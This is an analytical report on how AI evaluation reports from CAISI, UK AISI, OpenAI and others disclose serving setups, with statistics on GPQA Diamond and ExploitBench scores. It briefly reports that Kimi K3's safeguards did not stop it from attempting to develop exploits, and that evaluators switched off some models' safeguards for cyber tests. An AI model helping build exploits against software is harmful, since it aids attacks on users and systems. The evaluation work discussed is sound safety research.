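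OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and revised it six days later. In the revision, OpenAI clarified which alignment tests it had built after training the model, and added that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Google DeepMind's index page, *Model cards*, gives the date the company published or last updated each card, such as 13 October 2026 for Gemini 4 Argon.

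Both changelogs are good practice because they record what changed and when. Anyone citing a card should give the date of the version they used. Copying settings straight from the evaluation log would also reduce mistakes like the swapped names and effort levels.

Readers also benefit when the settings are easy to find. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* has an appendix titled "Evaluation Configurations and Scaffolds" and another on sample sizes and confidence intervals. Both begin on page 111, so the configurations take up less than a page. A company with such an appendix could add a column for the engine and number format without changing anything else.

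### CAISI's tests of Chinese open-weight models

CAISI has tested models from several Chinese developers, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the most informative account of serving. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers instead of using Z.ai's API or another company's hosted copy. It warns that tests of those services may give different results, particularly on security and safeguards. It tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through APIs.

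CAISI chose the FP8 version of GLM-5.2 over the FP16 version because a listing on OpenRouter suggested that Z.ai itself served FP8 to its users. A router's listing shows what a host declares, which is weaker evidence than a statement from Z.ai, and CAISI hedged its explanation accordingly ("seems to be"). The choice is sensible because the scores then apply to the version that most people probably use.

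The table covers four CAISI reports, one of which it wrote with UK AISI. "Not stated" means that the report itself does not give the information, though a document it cites might.

| | GLM-5.2 (July 2026) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (May 2026) | Kimi K3, with UK AISI (July 2026) | Kimi K2 Thinking (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the model ran | CAISI's cloud servers | Cloud GPUs, served by CAISI | Not stated | Not stated |
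| Engine | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Hardware | H200, B200 and B300 GPUs | H200 and B200 GPUs | Not stated | Not stated |
| Precision | FP8 version of the model | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Batching | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Developer's scores reproduced | GPQA Diamond, AIME 2026 | GPQA Diamond | Not stated | Not stated |

None of the four reports contains a reason for leaving out the inference engine, and CAISI has no commercial service to protect. CAISI already runs its agent tests in Inspect, so it could attach the server's configuration to its logs.

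CAISI describes other parts of its setup very precisely. For most of its agent tests, it gives each model a budget of weighted tokens, calculated as

*W* = *O* + 0.23 × *U* + 0.02 × *I*,

where *O* is the number of output tokens, *U* the number of unique input tokens and *I* the total number of input tokens, including repeats. The budget was 1 million weighted tokens for two of the benchmarks and 500,000 for a third. Because CAISI counts tokens instead of minutes, a slow engine doesn't use up the budget any faster than a quick one.

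CAISI also prints the prompt it used for mathematics, which came from Z.ai. Scores on those benchmarks were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it. That effect is larger than most of the measured effects of engines and chips, so CAISI was right to report it. CAISI does not say whether the other models in the table received the same prompt.

### How much a reproduced score proves

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on GPQA Diamond and AIME 2026, for which Z.ai had published scores, to rule out errors in its own setup and to confirm that FP8 did not significantly reduce accuracy. CAISI reports that it reproduced Z.ai's results, but it doesn't give Z.ai's scores, its own AIME 2026 score, or how close two scores had to be to count as a match.

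The check should catch large errors, such as a broken prompt template or an output limit that cuts off the model's reasoning, since these can lower scores by tens of points. It is much less likely to detect a small loss from quantization. If GLM-5.2 varies between runs as much as Qwen3 Thinking 30B did on GPQA, two single runs would typically differ by 3.6 points, which is several times the usual loss from FP8. On AIME, a single problem changes the score by 3.3 points.

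The choice of benchmarks also affects the results. CAISI (2026) made the same check for DeepSeek V4 Pro, using GPQA Diamond alone. It concluded that the model was about eight months behind the leading models, while DeepSeek's own results had put it about two months behind. The difference came largely from benchmarks that DeepSeek had not reported. On PortBench, in which an agent rewrites command-line programs in another language, the model scored 44 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60 per cent.

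GPQA's multiple-choice questions need no tools, so a server with a fault in its tool-call format could match DeepSeek's GPQA score and still do badly on PortBench. Some hosts of gpt-oss-120b had this kind of fault.

There is good evidence against a serious serving fault. On SWE-Bench Verified, which also requires an agent to use tools, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74 per cent, close to Opus 4.6's 79. It also trailed on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, scoring 46 per cent to Opus's 63. These results make it unlikely that the serving configuration explains the whole gap. Reproducing one of DeepSeek's published agent scores would have strengthened the case, because it would have tested the same parts of the server as PortBench.

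### Missing serving details for the Kimi models

CAISI's page on Kimi K2 Thinking gives scores but doesn't describe how CAISI ran the model. For methods, it refers readers to CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek's models, which NIST announced in September 2025 and where readers can find explanations of the benchmarks. Moonshot didn't release Kimi K2 Thinking until 6 November, so the earlier evaluation can't include details of the chips or number format CAISI used for this model.

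Referring to an earlier report saves space when the method stays the same. But the serving configuration usually changes with each model, because models differ in size and in which engines support them, so each report needs to describe it again.

For Kimi K3, the missing details affect how readers should interpret one of the main findings. UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, before Moonshot released the weights. The institutes must have used either a hosted service or an early copy of the weights, but they don't state which. They say they ran only a selection of tests "due to the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", which they don't describe. An update to the page on 12 August, by which time the weights were due to be public, added no explanation.

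The institutes found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws). What this finding covers depends on how the institutes accessed the model, which one clause could state. If they sent their requests through Moonshot's own service, any filters there failed too. If they ran the weights themselves, the finding is only about the model's training, and Moonshot's public service might block the same requests.

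The missing route matters less for the capability results. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, and the most capable US models completed 28.5. The institutes had turned off the US models' system-level safeguards for these tests. A difference in engine or precision is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 11 steps, although a badly configured server could.

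### Two scores for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench

The two July reports give different scores for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 security flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. For each flaw, the model tries to build the most powerful exploit it can, and CAISI checks for 16 signs of progress, which it calls flags, from reproducing a crash to taking control of the program. CAISI's own report gives GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4 per cent, with a standard error of 0.9, and the joint report gives it 24 per cent.

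The difference is about 2.6 points, or nearly three of those standard errors, but it may still be due to chance. The published errors for all four models with ExploitBench scores match the usual formula for a percentage, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), when *n* is 1,968, which is 41 tasks × 16 flags × 3 runs. CAISI therefore probably treated every flag in every run as a separate result. But results for flags in the same task tend to be correlated, because a model that takes control of a program has normally passed the earlier stages too. The real uncertainty is therefore probably larger than 0.9 points.

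Other explanations are possible. For its own report, CAISI rebuilt ExploitBench in Inspect, limited each task to 300 messages and turned on an option called AutoNudge. The joint report gives neither the message limit nor the AutoNudge setting. The institutes may also have served GLM-5.2 with another engine or number format, or counted the score differently.

Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, so its lead over GLM-5.2 is 8 points using the 24 per cent figure and almost 11 using the other. A sentence in the later report explaining whether the 24 per cent came from new runs, and what had changed, would have removed most of the doubt.

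### Judging GLM-5.2's score on GPQA Diamond

CAISI reports that GLM-5.2 answered 91.4 per cent of the GPQA Diamond questions correctly, with a standard error of 2.0 percentage points.

A second evaluator could repeat much of the run, because the questions and the FP8 weights are public, Z.ai publishes its recommended settings, and several companies rent out the same chips. But they would not know the engine and its version, the revision of the weights, the format of the KV cache or the batching limits. CAISI also lists three kinds of GPU without stating which it used for each benchmark, although changing only the chip has usually had a small measured effect.

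The score's 2.0-point margin is the standard error for one run of 198 questions, so it reflects uncertainty from the choice of questions but not from the inference engine. CAISI seems to have run each model once, since all five GPQA scores in its table correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 198 (181 for this score).

For the engine, the closest available comparison is Qwen3 Thinking 30B, a much smaller reasoning model whose GPQA scores had a spread of 3.45 points across six engines. Adding that to both sides gives these ranges:

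| What the reader wants to predict | Calculation | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the same questions, unknown engine | 91.4 ± 3.45 | 88 to 95 |
| Score on similar questions, unknown engine | 91.4 ± (3.9 + 3.45) | 84 to 99 |

The first range leaves out variation between repeated runs, so it is a little too narrow. Both ranges use a spread taken from elsewhere, which might be smaller for a model that answers 90% of questions correctly.

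Because these ranges are so wide, the order of the models in CAISI's table means little on this benchmark. GLM-5.2 beat DeepSeek V4 Pro by two questions. GPT-5.5 beat GLM-5.2 by eight, a gap of 4.1 points, but the standard error of that gap is about 2.5 points if the two scores are treated as independent. A paired comparison might show that GPT-5.5's lead is real, but it would require the results for each question. CAISI's broader conclusion, that GLM-5.2 is roughly level with GPT-5.2, rests on many benchmarks, so a few answers on one of them affect it much less.

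The most useful addition would be a sentence like this one, in which the details are invented:

> We ran GPQA Diamond with SGLang 0.5.13 on eight H200 GPUs, with a BF16 KV cache and at most 64 requests at once.

This information would let a second evaluator start from nearly the same setup, and CAISI must have had it when running the test.

### Judging GPT-6 Astra's score on ExploitBench

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 100 per cent on ExploitBench. News stories and other companies' tables usually repeat headline figures like this without the surrounding details.

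The benchmark is public, but outsiders can run GPT-6 Astra only through OpenAI's service, where safeguards are probably the biggest obstacle to reproducing the score. To measure GPT-5.5's ability on ExploitBench, CAISI used a version that ordinary customers don't have, with the system-level safeguards turned off. If OpenAI also turned them off to test GPT-6 Astra, a customer who repeated the test on the public service could get a far lower score because of refusals.

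The usual formula for the standard error is no help here, since it gives zero for a score of 100 per cent. A better way to set a bound is to ask how low the model's true success rate could be. Assuming that OpenAI used the same 41 tasks, a model with a 93 per cent chance of full marks on each one would still get full marks on all of them about one time in 20:

0.93⁴¹ ≈ 0.05.

The score is therefore compatible with a success rate of about 93 per cent on similar tasks. With a different serving configuration, the score on these 41 tasks could only stay the same or fall.

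The gain over earlier models is much too large for the engine or number format to explain. GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 per cent in CAISI's test, 59 points below the newer model. That difference is more than three times the largest gap between engines described earlier. It matters more whether OpenAI and CAISI allowed the same number of messages and counted success in the same way.

For this score, the name of the chip would add very little. The best sentence to print beside it would describe the version tested and the budget, as in this invented example:

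> We ran all 41 tasks three times in August 2026 on the weights and number formats used in our standard API, with cybersecurity safeguards turned off and at most 300 messages per task.

A customer would learn from this disclosure that the public service may refuse the same tasks. CAISI, which can obtain versions of closed models without those safeguards, would know how to set up a comparable test. OpenAI could publish it without revealing its engine, chips or costs.
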